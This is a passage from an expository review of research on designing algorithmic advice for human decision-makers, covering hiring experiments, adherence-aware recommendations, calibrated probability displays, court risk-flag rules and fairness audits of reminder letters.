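McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas with 1,083 people recruited online, who each made 25 decisions about invented applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Someone who used either piece of information alone perfectly would make 76% of decisions correctly. Participants could look at a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of their algorithm. They received a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct, and did not learn how they were doing.

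The published proportions imply that each type had two applicants for Engineering, two for Sales and one for Communications. The table shows which applicants were good and what each algorithm recommended.

| Type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
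| B and C | Good | Good | Bad | Hire | Hire | None | None |
| D | Good | Good | Good | Hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | Hire | Reject | Hire | Reject |

The predictive algorithm is the automation benchmark, which recommends hiring if most applicants of that type are good. The complementary algorithm applies the same rule to non-engineers only, because participants know engineers are always good and can hire them whatever it recommends. This changes the recommendation for type E from hiring to rejecting, since three of the five applicants are good but two of the three non-engineers are bad. The two triage algorithms make no recommendation for types B and C, where participants can make the right decision from the role alone.

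The next table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The first column is calculated from the applicant pool and, for types B and C under triage, from the decisions of unaided participants.

| Advice | If followed exactly | Actual result | Response effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5 | – |
| Predictive | 76.0 | 76.2 | +0.2 |
| Triage | about 74.6 | 78.8 | +4.2 |
| Complementary | 72.0 | 81.6 | +9.6 |
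| Complementary triage | about 70.6 | 80.1 | +9.5 |

With predictive advice, participants did no better than the algorithm alone. The other three algorithms produced complementarity, meaning participants did significantly better than either unaided people or the best algorithm alone. The complementary algorithm would have been a poor choice for automating the decisions, but it worked best as advice because participants mostly overrode it in the right cases.

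In theory, complementary triage is better still. A participant who used its advice and the role perfectly would make one mistake in 25, compared with two under the simpler complementary algorithm. The algorithms differ only on types B and C, where withholding advice helps if people use the role well. Unaided participants judged roughly 77% of these applicants correctly, while hiring them all would be correct for 80%.

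That can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants did best on types B and C in one of the groups that got no recommendations for those types. If people had responded to each recommendation the same way under both algorithms, complementary triage should have produced better results. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people perform worse when an algorithm is too complex. The 1.5-point gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

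Understanding the algorithm seems to matter. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 585 correctly answered every question about how their algorithm worked and 376 got at least one wrong. Both groups did equally well with the predictive algorithm, but only those who understood their algorithm did better with the other three. This doesn't prove that explaining an algorithm would improve decisions, because people who answer the questions correctly may just be more careful. The equal scores with predictive advice don't rule that out, since even a careless participant can get 76% there by following every recommendation.

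The task was also much simpler than real hiring. The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, and there was an obvious group of applicants for whom participants should ignore the advice. Participants had no favourites and would never meet the people they hired. About 35% of those who began the survey failed an initial comprehension test and could not take part. The experiment is good evidence that the automation benchmark can be the wrong advice to give, but a real firm shouldn't expect to gain the same 5 points by replacing it.

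### Learning from mistakes

A firm about to introduce its first algorithm knows much less than these researchers did. It may only have records of what managers decided without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule for this situation called learning from mistakes. For applicants with a given set of features, the rule recommends hiring if enough of those whom managers rejected were actually good, and rejection if enough of those they hired were bad.

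The number needed depends on ρ, the ratio of how likely people are to comply when their unaided decision would have been wrong to how likely they are to comply when it would have been right. If ρ is 1, they are equally likely to comply in both cases. If ρ is 2, they are twice as likely to accept advice that corrects a mistake as advice that creates one.

Let w be the share of rejected applicants who are actually good. A recommendation to hire gains 1 − c when it corrects a wrongful rejection and loses c when it leads to a bad hire. It therefore helps on average if ρ · w · (1 − c) is at least (1 − w) · c, or

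w ≥ c / (c + ρ(1 − c)).

In the example with 100 applicants, w is 0.4 and c is 0.6, so the algorithm should recommend hiring only if ρ is at least 2.25. A similar condition applies to recommending rejection. If neither condition holds, the algorithm makes no recommendation, and if both hold, it gives the advice with the larger guaranteed gain.

McLaughlin and Spiess applied the rule to the unaided decisions from their experiment. Each value of ρ below is one example from the range that produces that result.

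| ρ | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | None | None | Hire | None |
| 1 | None | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| 1.5 | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| 5 | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject |

When ρ is 1.5, the rule matches the predictive algorithm, and when it is 5, the rule matches the complementary one, which did best. The designer can't learn the right value from unaided decisions, so has to make a judgement about people. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians adopted correct advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time, which implies a ρ of about 1.8. In the hiring task, that value would lead a designer to the predictive algorithm, which achieved only about 55% of the complementary algorithm's improvement.

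The rule gives the best guaranteed improvement over unaided decisions, but only if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that people decide at least as well when the system makes no recommendation on a case as they did before it existed. This may not have been true of the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues, who missed more needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction than when they had no AI.

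The designer also has to know what would have happened under either decision. Because of the selective labels problem, a firm usually can't calculate w directly. The rule is easier to use for choosing antibiotics, where laboratory tests supply the missing outcomes.

### Withholding advice

Unlike deferral, withholding advice doesn't change who decides. The reason to do it is that a recommendation may make the person's decision worse.

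In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed an algorithm that interacts with its user and gives advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with fixed advice that was not tailored to them. They also responded more positively to the advice they received. This suggests that unnecessary advice does harm even when it doesn't mislead anyone, because people may learn to pay less attention.

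Advice can also do harm by repeating what the person already knows. Suppose a doctor initially thinks a patient is as likely to have a disease as not. A blood test multiplies the odds by 3 and her own examination divides them by 4, so the odds are 0.75 to 1 and she decides not to treat. An AI has seen the same blood test and a faint sign on a scan that multiplies the odds by 1.2, so it reports odds of 3.6 to 1. All the evidence together gives 3 × 1.2 / 4 = 0.9, which still favours no treatment. But if she takes the AI's report as entirely new information, she multiplies 0.75 by 3.6, gets 2.7 and treats the patient.

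*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this kind of double-counting, called correlation neglect. If the person and the AI share little information, she always benefits from the advice. If they share a moderate amount, a designer should withhold a weak AI's advice, but a sufficiently capable AI's advice helps more than the double-counting hurts. For example, if the sign on the scan multiplied the odds by 10, the doctor would still double-count the blood test and become too confident, but she would be right to treat. A designer can therefore have a good reason to withhold an older model's advice and show a newer model's, even though people make the same error with both.

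### Advice about a sequence of decisions

In a course of treatment, each decision affects which decisions come later. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person's response to advice on such decisions with an adherence level, θ. At each step, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she would normally have done.

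Suppose a patient's usual drug gives a health benefit of 10. A new drug gives 12 if the doctor adjusts the dose after a month, but only 2 if she doesn't. The doctor normally prescribes the old drug and is not used to adjusting doses. An algorithm recommends prescribing the new drug now and adjusting the dose next month.

| What the doctor does | Probability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes the old drug | 1 − θ | 10 |
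| Prescribes the new drug and adjusts the dose | θ² | 12 |
| Prescribes the new drug and doesn't adjust the dose | θ(1 − θ) | 2 |

The average benefit is 10 − 8θ + 10θ². With perfect adherence (θ = 1) it is 12, but at θ = 0.5 it is 8.5, which is worse than giving no advice. The plan is better than the old drug only if θ is above 0.8. Below that level, the algorithm should recommend the old drug, even though the new plan is better for anyone who completes it.

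The designer can find the best advice by working backwards. For a patient already on the new drug, the algorithm should always recommend adjusting the dose. Because the doctor might not adjust it, starting the new drug is worth 2 + 10θ instead of 12. The algorithm should recommend the new drug only if this value is more than 10. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that standard planning methods can also find the best advice in much longer problems, once the designer replaces the consequences of each recommendation with an average of the consequences of following it and ignoring it, weighted by how likely each is.

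They prove that at any adherence level θ between 0 and 1, a plan designed for perfect adherence does arbitrarily worse than usual practice on some problems. A plan designed for the actual θ can't do worse than usual practice, because the algorithm can always recommend usual practice. The best advice also stays the same over ranges of θ, and when θ is close enough to 1, it is the best plan for perfect adherence. A rough estimate of θ may therefore be good enough unless it falls near a point where the best advice changes.

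In one simulation, an algorithm advised an operator when to repair a machine. If the operator's usual practice was never to repair it, the ordinary plan was the best advice for any θ above 0.88, but below that it lost up to 13% of the achievable return. If the operator usually repaired the machine once it broke down, the loss was at most about 4%. Designers therefore need to know both how often people ignore the advice and what they do instead.

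This model leaves out private information, so the doctor's decision to follow a recommendation doesn't depend on anything about the patient that the algorithm can't see. If the decisions were also unrelated to each other, θ would change how much good the advice does but not which advice is best. Advice backfires here because the doctor may stop following it halfway, whereas in the hiring example it backfires because the manager knows more than the algorithm.

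A single θ is also a crude summary of how people respond. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) estimate θ while the system is running by counting how often the person takes the recommended action. The designer must already know what the person would usually do and be able to tell that action apart from the recommended one. If the algorithm recommends what the person was going to do anyway, their agreement is no evidence of adherence.

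In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model how adherence to treatment delivered through software changes over time. In their model, a patient's capacity to engage depends on past recommendations and on how well the patient followed them. A demanding recommendation could therefore be a mistake if it makes the patient less likely to follow the next one.

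*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the response in more detail, giving a probability for every action that might follow each recommendation in each context. This is useful when people adjust advice instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. For instance, if households always set their thermostats one degree above the recommended temperature, an energy company could recommend one degree less than it wants, although this may stop working once people notice it.

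Sun and colleagues, cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, applied a simpler version of this idea in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes and workers often choose a different box. The researchers changed the recommendation for orders where a worker was more than 50% likely to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Showing a probability

Many systems show people a probability instead of recommending an action. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, study a designer who can automate some cases and choose how much of the AI's assessment people see in the rest. Their method uses a curve, V(z), which gives the share of cases people get right when the AI puts the probability of a "yes" at z. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, the designer needs no other information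 about people. The curve already reflects their private information, bias and effort.

To use V(z), the designer compares it with the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of z and 1 − z if the AI's probabilities are calibrated. In their fact-checking experiment, people who saw a probability of 81% were right about 79% of the time, so the software should decide those cases. People who saw 57% were right about 64% of the time, so people should decide those. The shape of the V(z) curve shows whether to give the exact probability. If it bends upwards everywhere, people do at least as well with exact figures as with averages over groups of cases. If confident figures make people put in much less effort, the curve may bend downwards in places, and a less exact figure could work better.

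The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 participants, who each judged whether 30 statements were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o. The researchers then predicted how well five designs would work and tested those designs on about 2,000 other people. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software settles confident cases; people see the AI's probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
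| Software settles confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points, although their combined error was larger than chance would usually explain (p = 0.01). They also ranked the designs almost perfectly. Showing people the AI's probability helped only if they had to decide every case. Once the software decided the cases where the AI was confident, showing the probabilities for the remaining cases added almost nothing.

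The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see, whatever policy produced it. This can fail if people know some of what the AI knows. Suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. If she sees "50%" because the AI has no idea, she can only guess. But if "50%" is the average for a group of statements that the AI is certain about, half of them true and half false, she gets them all right because she knows the answers too. A milder version of this probably explains the largest error in the predictions. People without the AI's assessment did better than predicted, apparently because the statements that GPT-4o found easy were also easier for people.

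Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why people used the AI too little. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. An earlier experiment with radiologists found the opposite, so a designer can't assume that experts and amateurs ignore advice for the same reason.

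The researchers later replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, it judged 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. Assuming that people respond to a given probability as before, the best design would still send them 13.9% of cases, but this would raise accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the model's own. If people saw the model's probability and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Of 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked, 12 had a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

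### What each method must know about people

The methods differ in how much a designer has to find out and how much she has to assume.

| Method | Knowledge of people | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Automation benchmark | None | People follow every recommendation |
| Complementary advice, as in the hiring experiment | What they know privately and when they override | They use that knowledge well |
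| Learning from mistakes | Their unaided decisions, and a judgement about ρ | Silence from the system doesn't make them worse |
| Adherence-aware planning | Their usual practice and θ | Whether they follow advice is unrelated to private information |
| Sufficient statistic | Their accuracy at each probability shown | The same probability always gives the same accuracy |

Before a system exists, learning from mistakes is the only one of these methods that can use private information without first measuring it. Once people work with an AI that shows calibrated probabilities, the organisation can get the curve V(z) from its ordinary records, as long as it eventually learns the correct answers, which it often does in fact-checking. In bail or hiring, missing outcomes are still an obstacle, and a designer may get further by randomising some recommendations, including whether to make one at all.

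## Improving recommendations while the human response stays fixed

Zhou works out what a designer can achieve by changing only the recommendations, if judges, caseworkers and households keep responding as they do now. It makes sense to answer this before redesigning the collaboration. For example, an agency that knows how much it would gain by sending its reminders to different households can judge whether a better letter or a phone call is worth the extra money.

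A recommendation's effect on outcomes is how much it changes decisions multiplied by how much those decisions change outcomes. This calculation depends on several assumptions. One is that the person has no useful private information, yet such information is the best reason for having a person decide.

### What has to hold

The fixed-response assumption is that people will respond to a given recommendation in a given kind of case as they did before, even after the recommendation rule changes. Suppose an algorithm flags some defendants for supervision before trial, and judges supervise 60% of the flagged defendants who have a certain kind of record. The assumption requires that judges still supervise 60% of them after the designer changes who else is flagged. It doesn't require people to respond well or for any particular reason. A judge who distrusts the algorithm and ignores 40% of its flags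 satisfies the assumption as long as she keeps ignoring 40%. Zhou describes such decision-makers as "set in their ways" and cites earlier studies of judges in support.

As before, a recommendation must have no direct effect on the outcome. A reminder to renew food benefits would violate this if it listed local food banks, because a household might then eat better without renewing. One household's reminder must also not affect another household's outcome.

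The remaining assumptions concern what the analyst can learn from records. The first is that no unrecorded factor influences both the recommendation and what follows, which is true if a formula or a lottery sets the recommendation. The second is that no unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome, which is much harder to believe. The simplest version also assumes overlap in recommendations, meaning that similar cases received different recommendations. Zhou needs similar cases to have led to different decisions as well, because otherwise the analyst could not compare the results of acting and not acting.

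### What a recommendation is worth

Take all the cases with the same features x, and let b(x) be their average outcome if nobody acts. Acting adds τ(x) on average. If every case gets the recommendation, a share P(D = 1 | R = 1, x) of them lead to action, so

average outcome with the recommendation = b(x) + τ(x) · P(D = 1 | R = 1, x).

If none of them gets it,

average outcome without the recommendation = b(x) + τ(x) · P(D = 1 | R = 0, x).

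Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the value of recommending the action in one such case:

s(x) = τ(x) · κ(x).

Zhou calls s(x) the encouragement score. The derivation uses the same b(x) and τ(x) in both lines, which is correct only if the recommendation has no direct effect. It also uses the average benefit τ(x) for the people who act, which is correct only if they don't act on private information about who will benefit. If the human response also stays fixed, the designer can use today's κ(x) to predict the results of a new rule.

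The value of a rule is the value of recommending nothing plus the sum of s(x) over the cases in which the rule recommends the action. An agency that can afford a limited number of recommendations should therefore rank cases from highest to lowest s(x) and recommend the action in that order until the money runs out or s(x) falls to zero.

Suppose an agency can send letters reminding two groups of 1,000 households to renew their food benefits. In each group, 300 will renew without a reminder. Renewing helps the poorer households more, but they respond less to letters. The outcome is the number of households with enough to eat.

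| | Poorer households | Better-off households |
|---|---|---|
| Renew without a reminder | 300 | 300 |
| Renew with a reminder | 350 | 500 |
| Responsiveness, κ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Benefit of renewing, τ | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Value of one reminder, s | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Gain from 1,000 reminders | 25 | 40 |
| Gain if all 1,000 renewed | 350 | 140 |

With 1,000 reminders to send, the agency gains the most, 40, by sending them all to the better-off households, even though they benefit less from renewing. If it ranked households by τ, it would send the reminders to the poorer ones and gain only 25. Ranking by κ gives the right answer here but wouldn't always. A third group with a κ of 0.50 and a τ of 0.04 would respond most to reminders, but sending all 1,000 to that group would gain only 20.

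Even if the agency reminds everyone, it gains only 65, about 13% of the 490 it would gain if every household renewed. The shortfall is partly due to which households respond. If the two groups swapped their values of κ, reminding everyone would gain 110, although the average responsiveness and average benefit would be unchanged.

Responsiveness affects the choice only because reminders are scarce or costly. As long as a recommendation never makes people less likely to act, κ is at least zero, so s is positive only where τ is positive. A designer with free, unlimited recommendations can't do better than recommending the action wherever τ is at least zero, which is the automation benchmark. In the hiring example in which a manager had interviewed the applicants, the same benchmark led to harmful recommendations. The results differ because the manager had private information, which Zhou's main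 model leaves out.

If the agency sends reminders at random, it can estimate s without separating it into τ and κ, by comparing the outcomes of households that got a reminder with those that didn't. This comparison is noisy because most reminders change nothing. Suppose the agency tests reminders on a random half of the 1,000 households in each group, and about half of all households have enough to eat. If it only compares outcomes, it has more than a one-in-three chance of ranking the groups wrongly. It can lower that chance to about one in five by estimating κ from the renewals, estimating τ by comparing households that renewed with households that didn't, and multiplying the two. The extra precision comes from assuming that renewing households differ from the others only in recorded ways, so it helps little if that assumption is false.

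### When some cases were never flagged

An agency can send letters at random, but a court's algorithm normally follows a fixed formula. Suppose the algorithm flags every defendant with a risk score of 5 or more for supervision, and the court is considering flagging those who score 4 as well. Judges already supervise some defendants who score 4, so the court can compare outcomes with and without supervision. But it has no data on how often judges would supervise these defendants after a flag, because the algorithm has never flagged them.

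One option is to fit a curve to the flagged cases and read off its value at a score of 4. Zhou considers this unsatisfactory on its own, because the result depends on the curve's shape, which nobody can check where there are no flagged cases. The alternative is to calculate a range of possible values. If the response to a flag can't change too abruptly between similar scores, the response at 5 limits what it could be at 4.

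Suppose judges supervise 60% of flagged defendants at a score of 5, and this rate can change by at most 0.17 for each step in the score. Zhou used 0.17 in an application to electronic monitoring before trial because it was the steepest change in the part of the data with good overlap. The rate at d steps from 5 then lies between 0.60 − 0.17d and 0.60 + 0.17d, within the limits of 0 and 1. The table's rates for unflagged defendants are invented, but a real court could observe them.

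| Score | Supervised if flagged | Supervised without a flag | Responsiveness, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% to 77% | 35% | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| 3 | 26% to 94% | 30% | 0 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 9% to 100% | 25% | 0 to 0.75 |

The smoothness limit alone would allow κ to be slightly negative for scores of 3 and 2. The table excludes negative values on the assumption, which Zhou also makes in the monitoring application, that a flag never makes supervision less likely. The response is almost unknown three steps away from the flagged cases.

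Suppose that 80% of defendants with a score of 4 return to court if supervised and 60% do otherwise, so τ is 0.20. Multiplying τ by κ gives between 1.6 and 8.4 extra appearances for every 100 defendants flagged. Even the guaranteed gain of 1.6 improves on the present rule, though the court would still have to decide whether it justifies supervising at least eight more people. At a score of 3, the guaranteed gain is zero, so a cautious court should stop at 4 if flags or supervision have any downside.

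When action does harm, the worst case is at the other end of the range, where people respond most. A single formula covers both possibilities:

guaranteed gain = τ(x) × (midpoint of the range for κ) − |τ(x)| × (half its width).

At a score of 4, this is 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.016, or 1.6 per 100 as before. Zhou's method chooses the rule with the best guaranteed result overall, within any practical limits the designer adds. In the monitoring application, a rule that flags one pair of risk scores must also flag every higher pair, and the total number of flags can't exceed the current number. The chosen rule is still a simple grid of scores that a court could print on one page.

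Withdrawing flags raises the same problem in reverse. Every defendant who scores 5 has had a flag, so the court doesn't know how often judges would supervise them without one. It would have to estimate this from the 35% rate at a score of 4, which gives a range of 18% to 52%.

### Why the changes have to be small

The ranges widen as proposed changes move further from cases the court has seen. They soon become too wide for a designer to act on, so the method stops recommending anything new. This safeguard is useful because it works automatically.

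A large change may also alter how people respond, and the calculation doesn't account for this. The ranges cover uncertainty about people's current habits but not about whether those habits will last. If the court began flagging everyone who scores 2 or more, judges could infer much less about a defendant from a flag, and they might no longer supervise 60% of those who score 5. The 60% figure, the only response the court had measured, would then be wrong, as would every range based on it. Zhou therefore presents the method as a way of adjusting existing recommendations, or "optimizing local nudges".

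Even for a small change, the result depends on the smoothness limit. A court can measure how quickly responses change among scores where it has seen flags, but it has to assume they change no faster elsewhere. People may not respond smoothly near a threshold. If judges have learned to think of 5 as "high risk" and 4 as "moderate", their response to a flag could drop sharply between the two, which is where the designer wants to extrapolate. If the limit were 0.51 per step instead of 0.17, a flag at a score of 4 could lead to supervision anywhere from 9% to 100% of the time, so flags there would have no guaranteed benefit. An analyst should therefore report the limit at which the recommendation changes. In this example it is 0.25, because at that limit a flag might lead to supervision only 35% of the time, the same as no flag.

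### Bounding outcomes instead of responses

An analyst can also extrapolate outcomes directly, without modeling the human response. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for rules that follow a fixed formula. Standard methods of improving a rule weight each past case by the inverse of its probability of receiving the recommendation it got. These methods fail when evaluating a recommendation that had zero probability of being made.

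Ben-Michael and colleagues have recorded results for the existing rule, so they know another rule's outcomes where the two rules agree but not where they differ. They fill in each unknown outcome with the worst value that the smoothness limit allows, then choose the rule with the best total. The existing rule is always among the candidates and has no unknowns, so the chosen rule can't be worse on average if the limit is correct. If no other rule has a better total, the method keeps the existing one. With real data, they also widen the range of possible values to allow for sampling error.

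This caution can limit the improvement. In one of their simulated examples, acting helps everyone slightly, but the existing rule acts only at levels of 10 and above. The safe rule lowers the threshold to 4 and improves results by 2.5%. The best rule would act at every level and improve them by 4.2%.

Zhou's ranges can be much narrower because they rely on knowing what happens with and without the action. Among defendants with a score of 4, 60% return to court without supervision and 80% return with it. The return rate among flagged defendants with that score must therefore lie between 60% and 80%, however judges respond to the flag. An analyst who knows nothing about the outcome under a flag has to allow for any rate from 0% to 100%.

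A smoothness limit on outcomes narrows that range, but often not by enough. If supervision has the same effect at a score of 5, 72% of the flagged defendants there return to court. At a score of 4, where nobody has a flag, 67% return. To be sure that flags at 4 would help, the analyst must assume that the return rate under a flag is less than 5 percentage points lower at 4 than at 5. This is a strong assumption, because outcomes differ between scores for reasons unrelated to judges, including that the scores predict those outcomes.

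In return, bounding outcomes needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't have to separate the effect of a flag on the judge from the effect of supervision on the defendant. The judge can use private information, and the flag can change outcomes in some other way, because the outcomes they extrapolate already reflect both. They still need people to respond to a given recommendation as before, so their guarantee also fails if a new rule changes the response.

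The researchers applied the method to the Dane County bail trial. One part of the court's risk tool gives points for factors such as a current violent charge or earlier convictions, and it flags anyone with four or more points as a risk for new violence. Because the judge saw the tool's output in only half of the cases, the researchers could extrapolate the effect of showing it rather than the outcomes, which often vary more from case to case than effects do. They set the smoothness limit at three times the largest change between neighbouring point totals.

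The estimated effect hardly varied among defendants without a flag, so the limit for them was tight. Among flagged defendants, the estimated effect jumped between five and six points, which made the limit too loose to rule anything out. The researchers therefore knew something about the likely effect of removing flags but almost nothing about the effect of adding them.

Their safe rule depends on how much worse a new violent offence is than a flag. If it is between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe rule flags only defendants with six points, the highest total in the data, which removes 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the safe choice is to keep the existing rule. This threshold implies that, in the worst case, removing 11 flags would lead to about one more violent offence. Most courts would probably consider a violent offence far more than 11 times as bad as a flag, which would favour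 keeping the existing rule.

The researchers had even less success with the tool's main recommendation, which is either release or cash bail. The formula always recommends cash bail if either of two risk scores is above four, so the researchers could not tell what would happen if it recommended release in those cases. They could consider only stricter rules, and they had too little evidence to count those as safe.

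Penalizing flags also ignores how the judge responds to them. When Ben-Michael and colleagues penalized the judge's cash bail orders instead, they had to bound her decisions as well as the outcomes, since nobody knows how many orders a new rule would produce. They found no safe improvement to the violence flag. The method proposed changes only when they ignored sampling error, and those changes mostly reflected noise. The tool had little influence on the judge's decisions, which made its effects hard to measure and limited what any new rule could achieve. If κ is about 0.12, as the trial's counts suggest, and supervision or bail improved a defendant's outcome by as much as 0.20, reversing the advice for 100 defendants would change only about two outcomes.

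Zhou's narrower ranges might have found something in the same data, but Zhou tested them on records from Cook County, Illinois, so there is no direct comparison. The choice between the methods depends mainly on whether an analyst can believe that the records include everything that affects both judges' decisions and outcomes.

### The problem of private information

This premise is stronger than it looks, because it means that among cases with the same recorded features and recommendation, those where the judge acts would benefit from the action no more or less than the others. Within such a group, the judge's decision doesn't help identify who should get the action. Replacing the judge with a coin weighted to act equally often in each group would not make outcomes worse, and software that acted whenever τ(x) was positive would do at least as well as the judge.

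The premise may be roughly right for reminders. A household that never received the letter because it moved doesn't need food any less. But another household may skip the renewal because its income has just risen. Households like that have less to gain from renewing, so comparing those that renewed with those that didn't will overstate the benefit.

The hiring example shows how wrong the forecast can be. Recommending all 100 applicants raises the number the manager hires from 60 to 80, so κ is 0.20 compared with no recommendation. Of the 60 she hires unaided, 90% are good, so an analyst who looks only at them will estimate τ as 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and forecast a gain of 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6. In fact the firm loses 4, because most of the 20 extra hires are bad.

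If the firm can randomise the recommendation, it doesn't need the premise. It can compare results with and without the recommendation, find that s is −0.04, and stop recommending these applicants. The ranking by s and the rule for spending a budget stay the same, but s / κ now has a different meaning. Here it is −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.2, which is the average effect of hiring the applicants whom the manager hires only because of the recommendation, and doesn't measure the effect of hiring the other 80.

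This is the standard reasoning behind instrumental variables. An instrument shifts a decision, is unrelated to anyone's private information, and affects the outcome only through that decision. McLaughlin and Spiess treat recommendations as instruments from the start. In their model, private information influences both the decision and the outcome, so an analyst can't learn the effect of hiring by comparing people the manager hired with people she rejected.

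Zhou gives two conditions, either of which is enough for s divided by κ to equal τ(x), the average effect for everyone with those features. The first is that private information does not change how much the recommendation shifts the decision, and the second is that it does not change how much the action helps. The hiring example meets neither condition when the firm compares "hire" with no recommendation. It meets the first when the firm compares "hire" with "reject", because the manager follows either recommendation for a random half of the applicants. She hires 80 people when the recommendation is "hire" and 30 when it is "reject", for gains of 14 and 9. The gains differ by 0.05 per applicant, and dividing this by a κ of 0.50 gives 0.1, the true τ.

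Private information could also change who should get the agency's reminders. Better-off households come first because each reminder is worth 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040, compared with 0.025 for a poorer household. But households that renew only because of a letter may have needed it because they had little to gain from renewing. If renewing improves the outcome by less than 0.125 on average for the better-off households that a letter persuades, and still by 0.50 for the poorer ones, the reminders should go to the poorer group. An agency that randomises its letters across enough households can learn from the outcomes whether this is the case.

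A court with a fixed formula can't, because it has never given similar defendants different advice. Zhou says the premise is probably untrue of the monitoring decisions, and suggests a sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong the premise would have to be to change the conclusion. A number, Γ, limits how far private information can shift the odds of acting. Suppose judges supervise half of the defendants with certain features. If Γ is 1, private information has no effect and each has a 50% chance of supervision. If Γ is 1.247, the value Zhou uses, a defendant's chance can be anywhere from 44.5% to 55.5%.

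This seemingly small concession makes a large difference. Suppose 60% of supervised defendants and 40% of unsupervised defendants return to court, so τ appears to be 0.20. With Γ at 1.247, the unsupervised defendants might have returned anywhere from 50% to 68% of the time under supervision, instead of 60%. The supervised defendants might have returned 32% to 50% of the time without it, instead of 40%. So τ could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.28. Once Γ reaches 1.5, supervision may have no effect.

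Zhou chose 1.247 by leaving one recorded feature, the score for the risk of a new offence, out of the model of judges' decisions. In 95% of cases, this changed the predicted odds of supervision by a factor of 1.247 or less. The analysis therefore assumes that judges' private information matters about as much as that score, or less. This may understate the influence of private information, because the score for missing court, which stayed in the model, draws on several of the same facts, including pending charges and earlier convictions. Removing only one of the two scores therefore loses little information, whereas the records contain no such substitute for what a judge learns at a hearing. With this allowance for private information, Zhou's main results still pointed the same way, but they supported more cautious conclusions about which defendants benefit from supervision.

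Better bounds on τ would solve only part of the problem. In the hiring example, an analyst who knew that τ was exactly 0.1 would multiply it by a κ of 0.20 and forecast a gain of 2 from recommending everyone, when the firm actually loses 4. The forecast is wrong because the manager's private information determines both which applicants are good and which ones the advice leads her to hire, and averages across applicants cannot capture that connection.

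## Who gains when people respond unequally

Sending reminders wherever they do the most good in total can leave one group with most of the gain. Giving each group the same number of reminders doesn't prevent this, because a reminder helps only if someone acts on it.

Suppose an agency has 900 letters to divide among 1,000 English-speaking and 1,000 Spanish-speaking households. The letters are in English, so responsiveness, κ, is 0.20 for English speakers and 0.10 for Spanish speakers. The benefit of renewing food assistance, τ, is 0.40 in both groups, so every ten extra renewals leave four more households with enough to eat.

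| Letters to English / Spanish speakers | Extra renewals | Extra households with enough to eat |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 0 | 180 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| 450 / 450 | 90 / 45 | 36 / 18 |
| 300 / 600 | 60 / 60 | 24 / 24 |

If both groups receive the same number of letters, English speakers gain twice as much as Spanish speakers. To make the gains equal, Spanish speakers must receive twice as many letters as English speakers, and the total gain falls to 48.

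The Spanish speakers' gain would also be 18 if they responded as readily as English speakers but renewing helped them half as much. A translated letter would help if the gain is smaller because they respond less, but probably not if it is smaller because renewing helps them less. The agency therefore needs to measure the gap in actions, P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D = 1 | G = b), where G is the demographic group, separately from the gap in benefit.

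### An audit by group

Zhou recommends first finding the rule with the best total, without any fairness requirement, and then auditing it. The audit starts by estimating τ and κ for each kind of case and comparing the estimates between groups.

The next step is to check whether the people who benefit most are also the ones who respond most. This matters because the average value of a reminder is

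average of τκ = (average τ) × (average κ) + covariance of τ and κ.

Two groups with the same average τ and κ can gain different amounts from reminders. Suppose that in each group, half the households have a τ of 0.6 and half have 0.2, while half have a κ of 0.3 and half have 0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0.2, and their product is 0.08. The average reminder is worth 0.10 in a group where the households that benefit most also respond most, and 0.06 in a group where they respond least.

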